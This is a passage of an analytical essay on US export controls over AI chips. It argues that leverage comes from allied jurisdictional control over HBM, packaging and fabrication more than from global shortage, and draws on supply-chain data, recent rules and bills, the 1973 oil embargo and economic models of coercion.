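# Global Shortage and Allied Control as Sources of Export Control Leverage over AI Hardware

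## The stages of AI chip supply, and what export control leverage means

An export control requires sellers to get a government's permission before they send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit China's access to AI accelerators, the processors built to train and run AI models, and to many of their inputs. These controls give the United States leverage, meaning the ability to impose a loss on a target by withholding an input, whether to slow the target down or to win concessions from it. Claims of leverage can rest on two different properties of an input. The input may be in short supply worldwide, or firms that the United States and its allies can regulate may make nearly all of it.

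Advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor and its memory into one accelerator, shows why it matters whether leverage comes from a global shortage or from allied control. In September 2023 the chairman of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced processors, said that the world was short of packaging capacity, not AI chips, and that TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' needs (Shilov, *TSMC*, 2023). TSMC expanded, and the shortage eased during 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) still described capacity as short in the third quarter of 2026. Even if the shortage had ended completely, the United States would not necessarily have lost leverage over China. That depends on how firms make an accelerator and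 which of those firms a US rule can reach.

### How an accelerator is made

In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) counts more than 1,000 steps in advanced chip production, but five stages matter most here.

Engineers at companies such as Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon first design the processor with electronic design automation software. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* uses industry data from around 2021 to show that US firms supply almost all of that software. The design then goes to a factory, or "fab", where machines build the chip in layers by depositing thin films of material, projecting a circuit pattern onto them with light, and etching away what the pattern leaves exposed. Making these machines is a separate stage of supply. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet scanners needed to mass-produce the most advanced processors, while US and Japanese firms,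 among them Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, dominate the tools for depositing and etching.

TSMC fabricates most AI processors and, by Epoch AI's estimate, holds roughly 90% of the world's advanced fabrication capacity. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of vertically connected memory chips that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. The last stage is packaging, which joins the processor and the memory. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the processor and HBM stacks sit side by side on a thin slice of silicon that contains thousands of short connections between them. Companies such as ASE and Amkor offer similar services, but TSMC also does most of the packaging.

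The stages are complements, so a surplus of processors cannot make up for a shortage of memory. Fabrication happens about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and packaging about 8 weeks before, and the memory has to be on hand when packaging begins.

### How a US control reaches a foreign factory

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, issues the relevant export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Some provisions of its regulations determine which items fall under US jurisdiction. Others specify which of those items need a licence, for which destinations, buyers and uses, and how BIS will judge an application. A control is therefore not always a ban. BIS may approve a licence, examine each case on its merits, or start from a presumption of denial.

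BIS's *Part 734*, the regulations' chapter on jurisdiction, covers every item in the United States and every US-origin item elsewhere. It also covers foreign goods if controlled US content makes up more than a set share of their value, which is 25% for most destinations. An accelerator that TSMC makes in Taiwan could fall outside all three categories, because it may contain no US parts.

The foreign direct product rule closes that gap by extending US controls to goods that foreign factories make with US technology. The rule dates from 1959, and for sixty years it covered little beyond military items and satellites. In 2020 the first Trump administration widened it to stop foreign firms from supplying the Chinese company Huawei. *Out of Control* (Teter, 2026), a critical legal study, breaks the rule into three questions: what the foreign product is, what technology went into making it, and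 where or to whom it is going.

The rule covers an Nvidia accelerator made in a TSMC fab if the product, technology and destination all qualify. The product qualifies because it belongs to a listed class of high-performance chips. The technology qualifies if any essential machine in the fab, including testing machines, is itself the product of specified US technology or software. Given the position of US toolmakers, it would be hard to run a leading-edge fab without such a machine. The destination qualifies because the version of the rule for advanced chips applies worldwide. The accelerator is then under US jurisdiction, and TSMC needs a licence wherever another provision requires one, as for sales to China. HBM is in the same listed class, so the same reasoning applies to Samsung's factories in South Korea. BIS rewrote many of its AI chip provisions on November 19, 2026 but kept this worldwide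 scope, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A different version of the rule applies to companies on the Entity List, the BIS register of foreign organisations it regards as security risks. For some of those companies, the first question does not apply, and the rule can cover almost any product. Teter gives the example of Seagate, a disk-drive maker incorporated in Ireland, which BIS fined $300 million in 2023 for selling ordinary hard drives to Huawei. The drives were not on any control list, but the rule covered them because Seagate had coated their disks in Singapore with machines derived from controlled US technology.

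For chip-making equipment, BIS went further in December 2024 and claimed jurisdiction over certain foreign tools that merely contain a chip made with US technology. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) judges that this captures the entire supply chain outside China. That may be true on paper, but the same rule exempts companies headquartered in Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with comparable controls, so what ASML or Tokyo Electron may sell to China depends largely on Dutch and Japanese decisions. Some of the apparent US control therefore depends on the consent of allies, who can withhold it.

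### Denial and bargaining

A government can use this power in two ways. One is denial, which means withholding an input so that the target gets less of it or gets it later. Morrison Foerster describes the US controls since 2022 as an effort to limit the computing power that companies headquartered in China can obtain for frontier AI models. The November 2026 rule extends that effort beyond hardware sales by requiring a licence for advanced chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that supply significant computing power to these companies.

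Bargaining means offering to relax a control, or threatening to impose one, in return for something else. The clearest recent example is the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extended Entity List restrictions to firms at least 50% owned by listed companies. The Trump administration suspended the rule for a year, and in return China halted its restrictions on rare earth metal exports. In November 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. On the day the extension took effect, China's commerce ministry announced that it would suspend its own export controls on 16 US entities for two more months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

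The two uses conflict, because denial works for as long as the target goes without the goods, while bargaining requires the government to be willing to release them. The Affiliates Rule deal shows that a government may later bargain away a control it imposed for denial, and any estimate of such a control's long-run effect has to allow for that. Teter also takes the deal as strong evidence that the executive branch never thought the rule necessary for national security. That inference seems too quick, since a government can value a control and still value a supply of rare earths more.

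Khan's 2021 proposal covered both uses. It recommended that the United States and its allies deny China the most advanced chip-making equipment but continue to sell it chips for peaceful commercial purposes. China would then still depend on imported chips, and the allies would keep some influence over how Chinese organisations used them. Khan also suggested offering to reduce controls as a concession in talks over China's industrial subsidies.

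However, a deal over a licence is not leverage over China when an American company makes the concession. In December 2025, for example, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 accelerator to China in exchange for a payment to the US government. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) examines this arrangement.

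### Shortage and jurisdictional concentration

A shortage exists when buyers worldwide want more of an input at the going price than producers can deliver. Jurisdictional concentration means that most of the supply of an input is under the legal authority of one government, or of a group of governments that acts together. Concentration requires neither a shortage nor a monopoly. For example, the three HBM makers compete with one another, but governments in Seoul and Washington can regulate all of them.

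The word "chokepoint" is used for both global shortage and allied control, which tends to blur the distinction. Khan uses it for inputs that advanced chip production requires and that only the United States and its allies can supply, whether or not they are scarce. Epoch AI uses it for CoWoS packaging capacity when discussing what limits global AI chip production. Both usages are reasonable, but a reader who sees both could easily and mistakenly conclude that new packaging plants weaken an export control.

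Since either property can occur without the other, there are four combinations:

| | Concentrated in allied jurisdictions | Not concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Short worldwide** | High-bandwidth memory | Ordinary memory chips (DRAM) |
| **Not short worldwide** | Chip design software | Design of logic chips |

HBM and design software, in the left-hand column, are both firmly under allied control. Nearly all HBM makers are South Korean or American, and they cannot keep up with demand. Design software is not in short supply, because another copy costs almost nothing to produce.

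The examples in the right-hand column are less clear-cut, because allied firms lead at nearly every stage of this industry. Ordinary DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, rose in price by an estimated 50% in the last quarter of 2025 as manufacturers shifted production towards HBM. South Korean and US companies are the largest makers of both, but in ordinary DRAM China has a substantial producer of its own, CXMT, whose revenue had risen sharply by November 2026 according to DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026). Similarly, US companies lead in the design of logic chips, which perform calculations, but Lin finds that firms in China, Taiwan, South Korea and several European countries all hold meaningful shares of the market. A control on either would leave China with a large outside supply, meaning the amount a target can obtain from producers the control doesn't reach, including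 its own. Concentration is a matter of degree, so the line between the columns could reasonably be drawn elsewhere.

### The binding stage

Because the stages are complements, the scarcest one sets the output of the whole chain. If S is the amount of a stage's product that is available, and a is the amount each accelerator needs, then

number of accelerators = the smallest value of S/a across all the stages.

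The stage with that smallest value is the binding stage. Only extra capacity at this stage raises output, until another stage becomes binding.

The same formula applies to a single country, but with different quantities. For a country under export controls, S is its outside supply plus whatever licences, stockpiles and smuggling add. So the binding stage for the target may differ from the binding stage for the world. The invented figures below show how many million accelerators a year each stage could support. In this example, the world's packaging capacity doubles, and allies control all of the new capacity.

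| Stage | World, before | World, after | Target, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor fabrication | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| HBM | 8 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Packaging | 6 | 12 | 1.5 |
| **Accelerators made** | **6** | **8** | **0.3** |

World output rises by a third, but the target's output does not change, because the target was short of memory and already had more packaging capacity than it could use. If the target could package only 0.2 million, packaging would become its binding stage, but the expansion abroad would still not help it as long as the control kept it from buying the new capacity. The result would change if the control did not cover some of the new plants. On this reasoning, whether the end of a shortage reduces the controlling governments' leverage depends on who owns the capacity that ended it.

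In real supply chains, too, a stage with spare capacity for the world can be a hard limit for the target of export controls. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest US designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM, but only about 12% of its advanced processor fabrication. Fabrication was therefore a soft limit for them, since they could outbid phone and laptop makers for a larger share. Chinese designers of advanced accelerators can't do this at TSMC, because export controls block them whatever price they offer, and China's own fabs depend on foreign tools that the allies restrict.

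A global shortage and allied control can also affect the same stage. HBM became the tightest stage of the global supply chain in 2025, when demand exceeded what the three makers could supply, and AI Frontiers predicts that China's limited HBM production will also hold down Huawei's accelerator output. American buyers have to wait for supply, but export controls would still bar Chinese buyers if the shortage ended.

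The formula covers only the accelerators that a country makes itself. Imported finished accelerators bypass every stage in the table. For example, an H200 shipped to China under licence already has its memory attached.

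## What a worldwide shortage does to an export control

Every H200 that Nvidia sells to China uses memory and packaging capacity that could have gone into an accelerator for another customer. During a worldwide shortage, other customers have unfilled orders, so Nvidia can replace the sales it loses to an export control. When supply is ample, it may not be able to replace them. The cost of a control to the country imposing it therefore depends heavily on the state of the world market. The state of the market usually matters less for the target, and how much it matters depends on how much of the supply the control covers.

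### How a shortage rations an input

Suppose factories worldwide can deliver 100 units of some input each quarter, but buyers want 130 at the current price. New chip plants take years to build, so for now some buyers will have to go without the other 30.

Sellers can raise the price until buyers want only 100. The buyers with the least valuable uses drop out, and everyone else pays more. This happened with ordinary memory chips at the end of 2025.

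Many suppliers prefer not to charge regular customers as much as the market would bear, so a queue forms. If customers order 130 units a quarter and suppliers deliver 100, the backlog grows by 30 units a quarter. After a year it reaches 120 units, and a new order waits more than three and a half months if nobody cancels. Buyers who expect a wait may also order more than they need, so the queue can overstate real demand.

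Large customers try to avoid the queue by reserving capacity in advance, often with a prepayment. In the short run this creates no extra units, so it shifts the shortage onto buyers without contracts. If contracts cover 70 of the 100 units, the remaining buyers want 60 but can get only 30, or half of what they ordered. If the units were shared in proportion to orders, every buyer would get about 77%. Startups and universities are more likely than big cloud companies to lack contracts.

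A shortage affects buyers regardless of their nationality. A Chinese company with cash and a long-term contract can do better than an American university with neither. A shortage alone therefore doesn't let a government single out a target, but an export control does, because it excludes a buyer no matter what price they offer.

### One control in four markets

An invented example shows how a shortage and an export control interact. At the going price, the target wants 26 units and all other buyers together want 104, for a total of 130. In the tight market, capacity is 100 and sellers fill the same fraction of every order, so the target gets 20 units and the others get 80. In the slack market, capacity is 160, so every order is filled in full and 30 units of capacity go unused.

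A group of allied governments then bans sales to the target. The result depends on the allied share, the fraction of supply that these governments can withhold. The next section gives a formula for this share. The table compares a share of 100% with one of 60%. In the 60% cases, allied and outside producers initially sell in proportion to their capacity.

| Market | Allied share | Target's purchases | Other buyers' purchases | Allied sales |
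|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tight** | 100% | 20 → 0 | 80 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| **Slack** | 100% | 26 → 0 | 104 → 104 | 130 → 104 |
| **Tight** | 60% | 20 → 20 | 80 → 80 | 60 → 60 |
| **Slack** | 60% | 26 → 26 | 104 → 104 | 78 → between 66 and 78 |

With a share of 100%, the target loses its entire supply in both markets, but the effect on sellers differs. In the tight market, other buyers immediately take the 20 units that the target used to get, so allied sales stay at 100. In the slack market, other buyers already have all they want, so allied sales fall from 130 to 104.

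If C is capacity, D is total demand at the going price and T is the part of that demand that comes from the target, then under full allied control

lost sales = min(C, D) − min(C, D − T).

With these figures, the ban does not reduce unit sales as long as capacity is no more than 104. At a capacity of 110, there would still be a shortage without the ban, but the ban reduces sales by 6 units. A ban therefore leaves unit sales unchanged only if the shortage is at least as large as the target's own demand. Even then, sellers get a lower price, because buyers seeking 104 units will not bid up the price of 100 units as much as buyers seeking 130 would.

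If allied firms supply 60% of the market, the target can turn to outside producers, who make 40 units in all. In the tight market, it bought 12 units from allied firms and 8 from outside producers before the ban. After the ban, it pays slightly more than other customers and buys all 20 from outside producers. The customers it displaces buy the 12 units that allied firms used to sell to the target, so allied sales don't change.

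In the slack market, allied firms used to sell the target 15.6 units. The outside producers have 12 units of idle capacity, and if they use all of it, allied sales fall from 78 to 66. The allies would then lose business to their competitors without depriving the target of anything. If the outside producers don't raise output, their displaced customers switch to allied firms, and allied sales stay at 78.

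The target's loss depends mainly on the allied share, and the sender's cost depends on how tight the market is. This result rests on several assumptions. The outside product has to be as good as the allied one, and the outside producers have to be willing to sell. They also need enough capacity. At an allied share of 90%, the target would lose 10 units in either market, however much it offered. In the cases with full allied control, nobody smuggles or resells. Capacity stays fixed throughout, which is reasonable for a few quarters but not for a decade.

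The assumption that the target can outbid others matters most when the market is tight. Suppose outside producers honour their existing contracts and won't move the target up the queue. In the tight market, the target keeps the 8 units it already bought from them and loses the other 12. In the slack market, it can add the 12 idle units to the 10.4 it already bought outside, so it loses at most 3.6. A shortage can therefore strengthen an incomplete control, because the outside supply is already committed to other buyers, and the control weakens when the shortage ends. If the allied share is 100%, the end of a shortage can't weaken the control this way, because there is no outside supply to free.

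### The Arab oil embargo of 1973

*International Power* (Liu and Yang 2025), an economic study of coercion through trade, uses the Arab oil embargo as its first example. The embargo began during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. It is a good historical test because the Arab producers both cut production and banned shipments to particular countries, two measures that are easy to confuse.

On October 17 the producers agreed to reduce output by at least 5% a month, and in November they deepened the cut to about 25% of September's output. Other countries made up little of the difference, so world output fell by roughly 7%. The tight supply allowed OPEC, the wider organisation of oil exporters, to raise the official price of its benchmark crude from about $3 a barrel in early October to $11.65 in January. Every importer faced the higher price, including countries such as Japan and India that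 the embargo did not name. In the United States, federal price controls held down the price of petrol, so part of the shortage showed up as queues at filling stations.

The ban on shipments, aimed mainly at the United States and the Netherlands, achieved much less. International oil companies sent Arab oil to the permitted destinations and redirected cargoes from Iran, Venezuela, Nigeria and elsewhere to the embargoed ones. Both target countries had shortages, but these were not clearly worse than those of importers that the embargo spared.

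This case is close to that of a tight market in which the countries imposing the control hold only part of the supply. The Arab producers' share of world oil output was nearer a third than the roughly 52% that Liu and Yang give. Their figure fits OPEC as a whole, including Iran and Venezuela, which took no part in the embargo. With either share, other producers' output would have been more than enough to replace what the Americans and the Dutch had been buying from Arab producers.

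The production cut did give the Arab producers bargaining power. Japan and several European governments moved towards the Arab position on the war within weeks, partly in the hope of escaping further cuts. The producers also earned far more while selling less oil. But they got these results by making oil scarce for nearly everyone. In *Matteo Maggiori on Geoeconomic Power & the U.S. Dollar's Role* (Singh, 2026), Maggiori, a Stanford economist, says that a single oil producer has little power because buyers can go elsewhere, while OPEC at its peak had a great deal because it controlled many sources at once. That seems right but incomplete, since in 1973 control of many sources let the producers raise the world price but didn't let them cut off one particular country.

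The effects of the 1973 Arab oil embargo are hard to separate from those of the production cut, because the two began within days of each other and American price controls blurred the results. The embargo is still a useful comparison for the US chip controls, which also restrict shipments. But they are not paired with a production cut, because TSMC and the memory makers are expanding as fast as they can. The Arab producers also had no authority over other countries' oil shipments. The foreign direct product rule gives the United States a form of that authority over chips, and there is little outside supply of HBM for anyone to reroute.

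### Short-supply controls in US law

A government can also restrict exports during a shortage to keep goods at home. The Export Administration Act of 1979 allowed the United States to control exports for national security, for foreign policy, or to protect the economy from an "excessive drain of scarce materials". Controls of the last kind are called short-supply controls. The United States had imposed a similar control in 1973, when it briefly embargoed soybean exports.

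The Act's procedure for scrap metal shows what is needed to justify such a control. An industry group could petition the Commerce Department for export limits. The department then asked whether exports had risen relative to domestic supply and demand, whether domestic prices had jumped or buyers had gone short, and whether exports were at least as important as any other cause of the price rise or shortage. The foreign customer's identity and intentions were irrelevant. If domestic supply recovered, the limits were no longer justified.

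The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which replaced most of the older law, gives national security and foreign policy, but not scarcity, as the reasons for controls. Part 754 of the export regulations contains the short-supply controls that survive under other statutes. They cover a few unrelated goods, such as unprocessed western red cedar and petroleum from the naval reserves. Congress restricted exports of crude oil, once the most important item, in 1975 in response to the oil crisis and lifted the restrictions in 2015. AI chips have never been on the list, so limiting their export because of a domestic shortage would require a new rule.

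### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren proposed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act, which would have given US buyers priority over buyers in China and certain other countries. They submitted it that September as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 2025).

Under that text, a company that wanted to sell an advanced chip to a Chinese customer would first have to publish the price and quantity. US buyers would then have at least 15 business days to request some or all of the chips on the same terms, and those who did would have priority over the Chinese customer. The seller would also have to certify that it had no backlog of US orders for that chip or a comparable one, that it expected the sale neither to cause such a backlog nor to reduce production capacity for US buyers, and that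 it was not offering foreign customers better terms. The Commerce Department would have to refuse a licence without this certification.

The bill's right of first refusal looks like a short-supply control, but unlike the scrap metal procedure, it exempted exports to most US allies. A chip sold to a German company leaves one fewer for an American startup, just as a chip sold to a Chinese company does, but only the sale to the Chinese company would have triggered the right of first refusal. The bill was evidently meant to address concerns about China as well as waiting times.

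The bill's non-binding statement of policy treats these two worries separately. It recommends denying licences for the most powerful chips regardless of market conditions. It defines these as chips with a "total processing power", the US regulatory measure of computing speed, of 4,800 or more. For less advanced chips, it recommends restrictions only while American buyers are waiting for the same chips and cannot get them.

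The Senate passed the defence bill with the GAIN amendment in October 2025 by 77 votes to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, urged Republican senators to drop the amendment, and that the administration feared it would undermine a strategy of flooding world markets with American chips. The House version did not include the amendment, and negotiators left it out of the final law. Banks and five other senators reintroduced it as a separate bill, but BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, shows no action since its referral to the Senate Banking Committee on November 6, 2025.

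Another bill by Banks, the AI OVERWATCH Act, revives part of the idea. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) describes the version that went into the Senate's defence bill in July 2026. That version would prohibit exports of the most advanced AI chips to countries of concern for 18 months, regardless of supply. Before approving a licence for less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that the exports would not undermine US supply or divert manufacturing capacity. American buyers would not get a right of first refusal.

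On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed including a group of chip bills in the final defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI OVERWATCH is one of the bills and that Scott's approval was the last the negotiators needed. Congress had not yet passed the package.

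### The January 2026 rule on the H200

The US government already applies supply conditions of this kind to one group of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, changed the review of exports to China of the H200 and comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Case-by-case review applies to chips below 21,000 on the processing scale, more than four times the threshold for outright denial proposed in the GAIN AI Act.

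To qualify, an exporter must certify that the US supply of the product is large enough that the sale will not delay any US customer's existing or new order for any of the exporter's advanced chips. It must also certify that the sale will not divert foundry capacity (capacity to fabricate processors) that would otherwise be used to make similar or better chips for US users. Total exports of the product to China may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to US customers since the product's launch. Other conditions are unrelated to supply, such as excluding military users and requiring a laboratory in the United States to test the chips before export.

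Banks's office says the rule incorporates the core principles of the GAIN AI Act. The rule does include the Act's ban on delaying US orders, but it doesn't give American buyers notice of a sale or a chance to claim the chips. Those buyers depend on the exporter's certification and on BIS's willingness to check it.

The rule's wording is also open to dispute. The exporter may take "normal lead times" into account, and after a year or two of shortage, a long wait can look normal. The condition on diversion covers foundry capacity but does not mention HBM or packaging, which were scarcer than foundry capacity for American chip designers in 2025. An H200 that used HBM that would otherwise have gone into a newer chip would breach the rule only if the exporter or BIS could trace a delayed US order to it.

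The 50% cap works differently from the other supply conditions. If chips became plentiful, an exporter could easily show that it was delaying nobody, but the cap would still apply. BIS says the conditions are also meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, which would remain a reason for denial even without a shortage.

Sales under the rule were substantial for a while. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts Nvidia's licensed sales there at $2.4 billion for the quarter ending October 25, 2026. HBM and packaging were both still in short supply then, so either these chips delayed no American order, or BIS did not apply the condition very strictly.

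In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips and had none in its forecast. She gave no reason. Reuters had already reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants to reduce its dependence on US technology, had withheld approval for large-scale imports. The US policy of case-by-case review remains in place, but for now China's own restrictions appear to limit H200 imports more than US policy does.

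### Does a chip sold to China cost an American buyer one?

Supporters of these supply conditions argue that, in a shortage, each chip sold to China is one fewer for buyers in the United States. *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*, issued when the Senate passed the GAIN amendment, argues that small businesses and startups should not have to wait behind China's technology giants. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, makes the same argument in support of AI OVERWATCH. The GAIN text extends the argument from finished chips to factories, on the grounds that production for China takes up capacity that could serve Americans.

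The worked example supports this displacement argument only in the tight market. There, a ban with full allied control raises other buyers' purchases from 80 to 100 units, so each unit withheld from the target goes to another buyer. In the slack market, other buyers purchase 104 units both before and after the ban.

Even in a tight market, chips that are not sold to China may not go to American buyers. Buyers in Europe or the Gulf may offer just as much for them, and American customers may not want an H200 when newer chips are on sale. In that case, a sale to China displaces an American order only by using inputs that the newer chips need, and the exchange is not one for one. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM and Nvidia's newer B300 has 288, so giving up two H200s would free about enough memory for one B300, if the memory makers could switch between the two types. On that rough measure, the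 H200s in Hong Kong contain as much HBM as some 290,000 B300s. If they were made while memory was short, making them probably left less supply for other buyers, and most Chinese customers have not received them either.

A more basic reply is that displacement is a reason for a ban only until producers can fill every order, which in the example happens when capacity reaches 130. Denial, meaning limiting the computing power available to Chinese AI developers, remains a reason after that, because a ban removes 26 units from the target in the slack market, slightly more than in the tight one.

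The White House objected to the GAIN AI Act for a different reason. Officials who want the world to build on American technology see sales to China as a benefit in themselves. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the H200 rule in a bureau statement on the grounds that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Someone who accepts that view could still support priority for American buyers during a shortage, but would have no reason to keep restricting the H200 afterwards. Those who want to deny China the chips should be wary of relying on the displacement argument, because it will fail when supply exceeds demand. Each banned sale will then be lost revenue, and chipmakers with unsold stock will have good reason to lobby for licences.

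## Why control by allied firms gives leverage

In the last section's example of a slack market, nobody was short of the input, yet a ban with full allied control still left the target with none because it had nowhere else to buy. Economists have studied this kind of power since the 1940s, and recent models show why so much of it depends on the last few per cent of supply.

### From trade dependence to hubs

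The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic argument in his 1945 book *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, which examined how Nazi Germany had used trade to gain influence over its neighbours. According to *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), Hirschman's point was that trade can benefit both sides unequally. A small country that traded mostly with Germany would suffer badly if that trade stopped, while Germany would hardly notice. Germany could therefore threaten to stop trading, and the small country had no comparable threat.

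Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) moved the argument from pairs of countries to networks. Financial and information networks tend to grow unevenly, so a few hubs end up with most of the connections. A government with legal authority over a hub can cut an adversary off (the "chokepoint effect") and watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). That authority matters much more than how much the government's own country trades with the adversary. TSMC's factories are such a hub, and the foreign direct product rule gives Washington some authority over them even though they are in Taiwan.

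### The gap between two profits

*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) turned these ideas into a formal model. A powerful country, the "hegemon", makes demands of foreign firms and governments that it has no direct legal control over. They comply only if doing so would leave them better off than losing what the hegemon can withhold.

Suppose a company earns $100 million a year with access to an input and $40 million without it. It should accept any demand that costs it less than $60 million and refuse anything more expensive. If a second supplier appears, and the company could earn $90 million by switching to it, the most the hegemon can demand falls to $10 million. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), the same three economists write this gap as

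power = log V − log V°,

where V is the target's profit with the input and V° is its profit without it, after it has found the best replacements it can. The logarithms make the gap a proportional one. For the company above, it falls from 0.92 to 0.11 when the second supplier appears.

The hegemon can widen the gap by threatening to withhold several things at once, such as chips and access to the dollar-based financial system. To identify which inputs are worth threatening to withhold, Clayton and colleagues look for ones that many firms use, that add a lot of value and that have poor substitutes. An input can meet all three conditions even when its makers have spare capacity.

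The model is mainly about bargaining, where a threat works best if the hegemon never has to carry it out. Under denial, the government withholds the input without asking for anything. The gap then measures the damage to the target rather than the largest concession the government could get.

### Why the last few per cent matter so much

To estimate the gap, Clayton and colleagues need to know how much worse off a buyer is when some of its suppliers disappear. Suppose a country buys several foreign versions of an input, and suppliers under the hegemon's control receive a share ω of that spending. If the hegemon withholds their products, the price index of the foreign basket rises by a factor of

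(1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily buyers replace one source with another. The price index is the lowest cost of getting a given amount of use out of the basket. It rises even though the remaining suppliers charge the same as before, because the buyer now has to manage with a poorer selection.

The expression follows from a standard model of demand, in which the price index is a sum over suppliers raised to the power −1/(σ − 1). Each supplier's term in the sum is proportional to its share of spending, so removing suppliers with a combined share ω leaves 1 − ω of the sum. The table shows the resulting increase in the price index for a low and a high elasticity.

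| Share withheld (ω) | Poor substitutes (σ = 2) | Good substitutes (σ = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| **85%** | 6.7 times | 1.5 times |
| **95%** | 20 times | 1.8 times |
| **99%** | 100 times | 2.5 times |

At 100%, the increase is infinite for any σ above 1, because no amount of money buys a foreign version of the input.

For a country with no production of its own, power in this model is proportional to the logarithm of the increase. When a rival supplier grows from 1% of the market to 10%, the hegemon's share falls from 99% to 90% and it loses half its power. When the rival grows from 10% to 20%, the hegemon loses only another 15% of its original power. These proportions are the same for every value of σ. The first rivals reduce the hegemon's power most because they give the target an alternative it lacked, while later rivals only improve on it.

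Clayton and colleagues see this pattern in Russia's preparations for financial sanctions. After its 2014 invasion of Crimea, Russia developed a domestic payment system and connected to Chinese ones. These alternatives never came close to matching the Western system, but the economists think they help explain why the sanctions imposed after 2022 had a somewhat muted effect.

The choice of σ makes a big difference. Clayton and colleagues use 6 for goods in general and 1.78 for financial services, and they warn that such elasticities are notoriously hard to estimate. Neither figure is an estimate for AI hardware. Designers build an accelerator around a particular kind of memory and packaging process, so the right value is probably closer to 2 than to 6 in the short run. Buyers could switch more easily if they had a few years to redesign their products.

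Home production also reduces the harm from a cutoff. The expression covers only the foreign basket, but in the full model the target can shift spending to its own producers. Suppose a country spends 80% of its budget for an input abroad, the hegemon controls 99% of those imports, and σ is 2 between all sources, home and foreign. Losing the hegemon's supply then makes the foreign basket 100 times as expensive, but the price index for the whole input rises to only 4.8 times its original level.

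### What the expression leaves out

The expression contains shares and substitutability but no measure of shortage, so it gives the same result for a market with a year-long backlog as for one with idle factories if the shares and σ are the same. This supports the view that jurisdictional concentration gives leverage even without scarcity. It doesn't show that scarcity makes no difference, because Clayton and colleagues assume there is none. They treat the target as a small economy that can buy as much as it likes at constant prices and has time to rearrange its purchases.

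Those assumptions require outside suppliers to sell the target far more than before. If a target gets 5% of its imports from outside the hegemon's control, loses the other 95% and keeps its spending on the basket unchanged, it will buy 20 times as much from the outsiders as before. A small country might manage that, but China might not. Suppose China accounts for 20% of world demand for some input, and outside suppliers make 5% of world output. If total supply just matches total demand, China could buy everything the outsiders make and still have only a quarter of what it wants. If the outsiders are already at full capacity and honour their contracts with other customers, China will get even less.

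The expression therefore understates the loss that an incomplete control causes a large target, and a shortage can add to that loss. When outside suppliers are at full capacity, their effect on a control may be different over several years, because high prices also encourage them to expand.

The argument about the first rivals is also weaker when the target country is large. In the same example, outside suppliers with 1% of world output could meet 5% of China's demand, suppliers with 10% could meet half, and suppliers with 20% could meet all of it. The first units of outside capacity are still worth the most, because China would put them to their most valuable uses, but a small supplier could not meet all of China's demand as it could a small country's.

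In *Economic Power in International Trade*, Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) use nearly the opposite assumptions to simulate a near-complete break in trade between each pair of countries, based on a 2022 table of trade among 80 economies and 50 industries. Prices are fixed, and no supplier can sell more than it did before the break. Buyers who lose a supplier turn to their remaining ones in proportion to what they already bought from each, and 30% of the displaced trade is never redirected to another partner. A US–China break reduces economic activity by 1.4% in China and 0.6% in the United States.

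These figures cover all trade between the two countries, so they are weak evidence of the effect of withholding one input. The 30% is also an assumption, and the true figure for leading-edge chips could be far higher. But the model fits the first months of a control better than Clayton and colleagues' model does, when outside factories have no spare capacity for new customers.

### Small costs and large losses

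An input can be essential to a product and still make up very little of its cost. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses a standard result from production theory to work out what follows from this. If C is the cost of making one unit of a product, p the price of an input and θ that input's share of the cost, then

∂ln C/∂ln p = θ.

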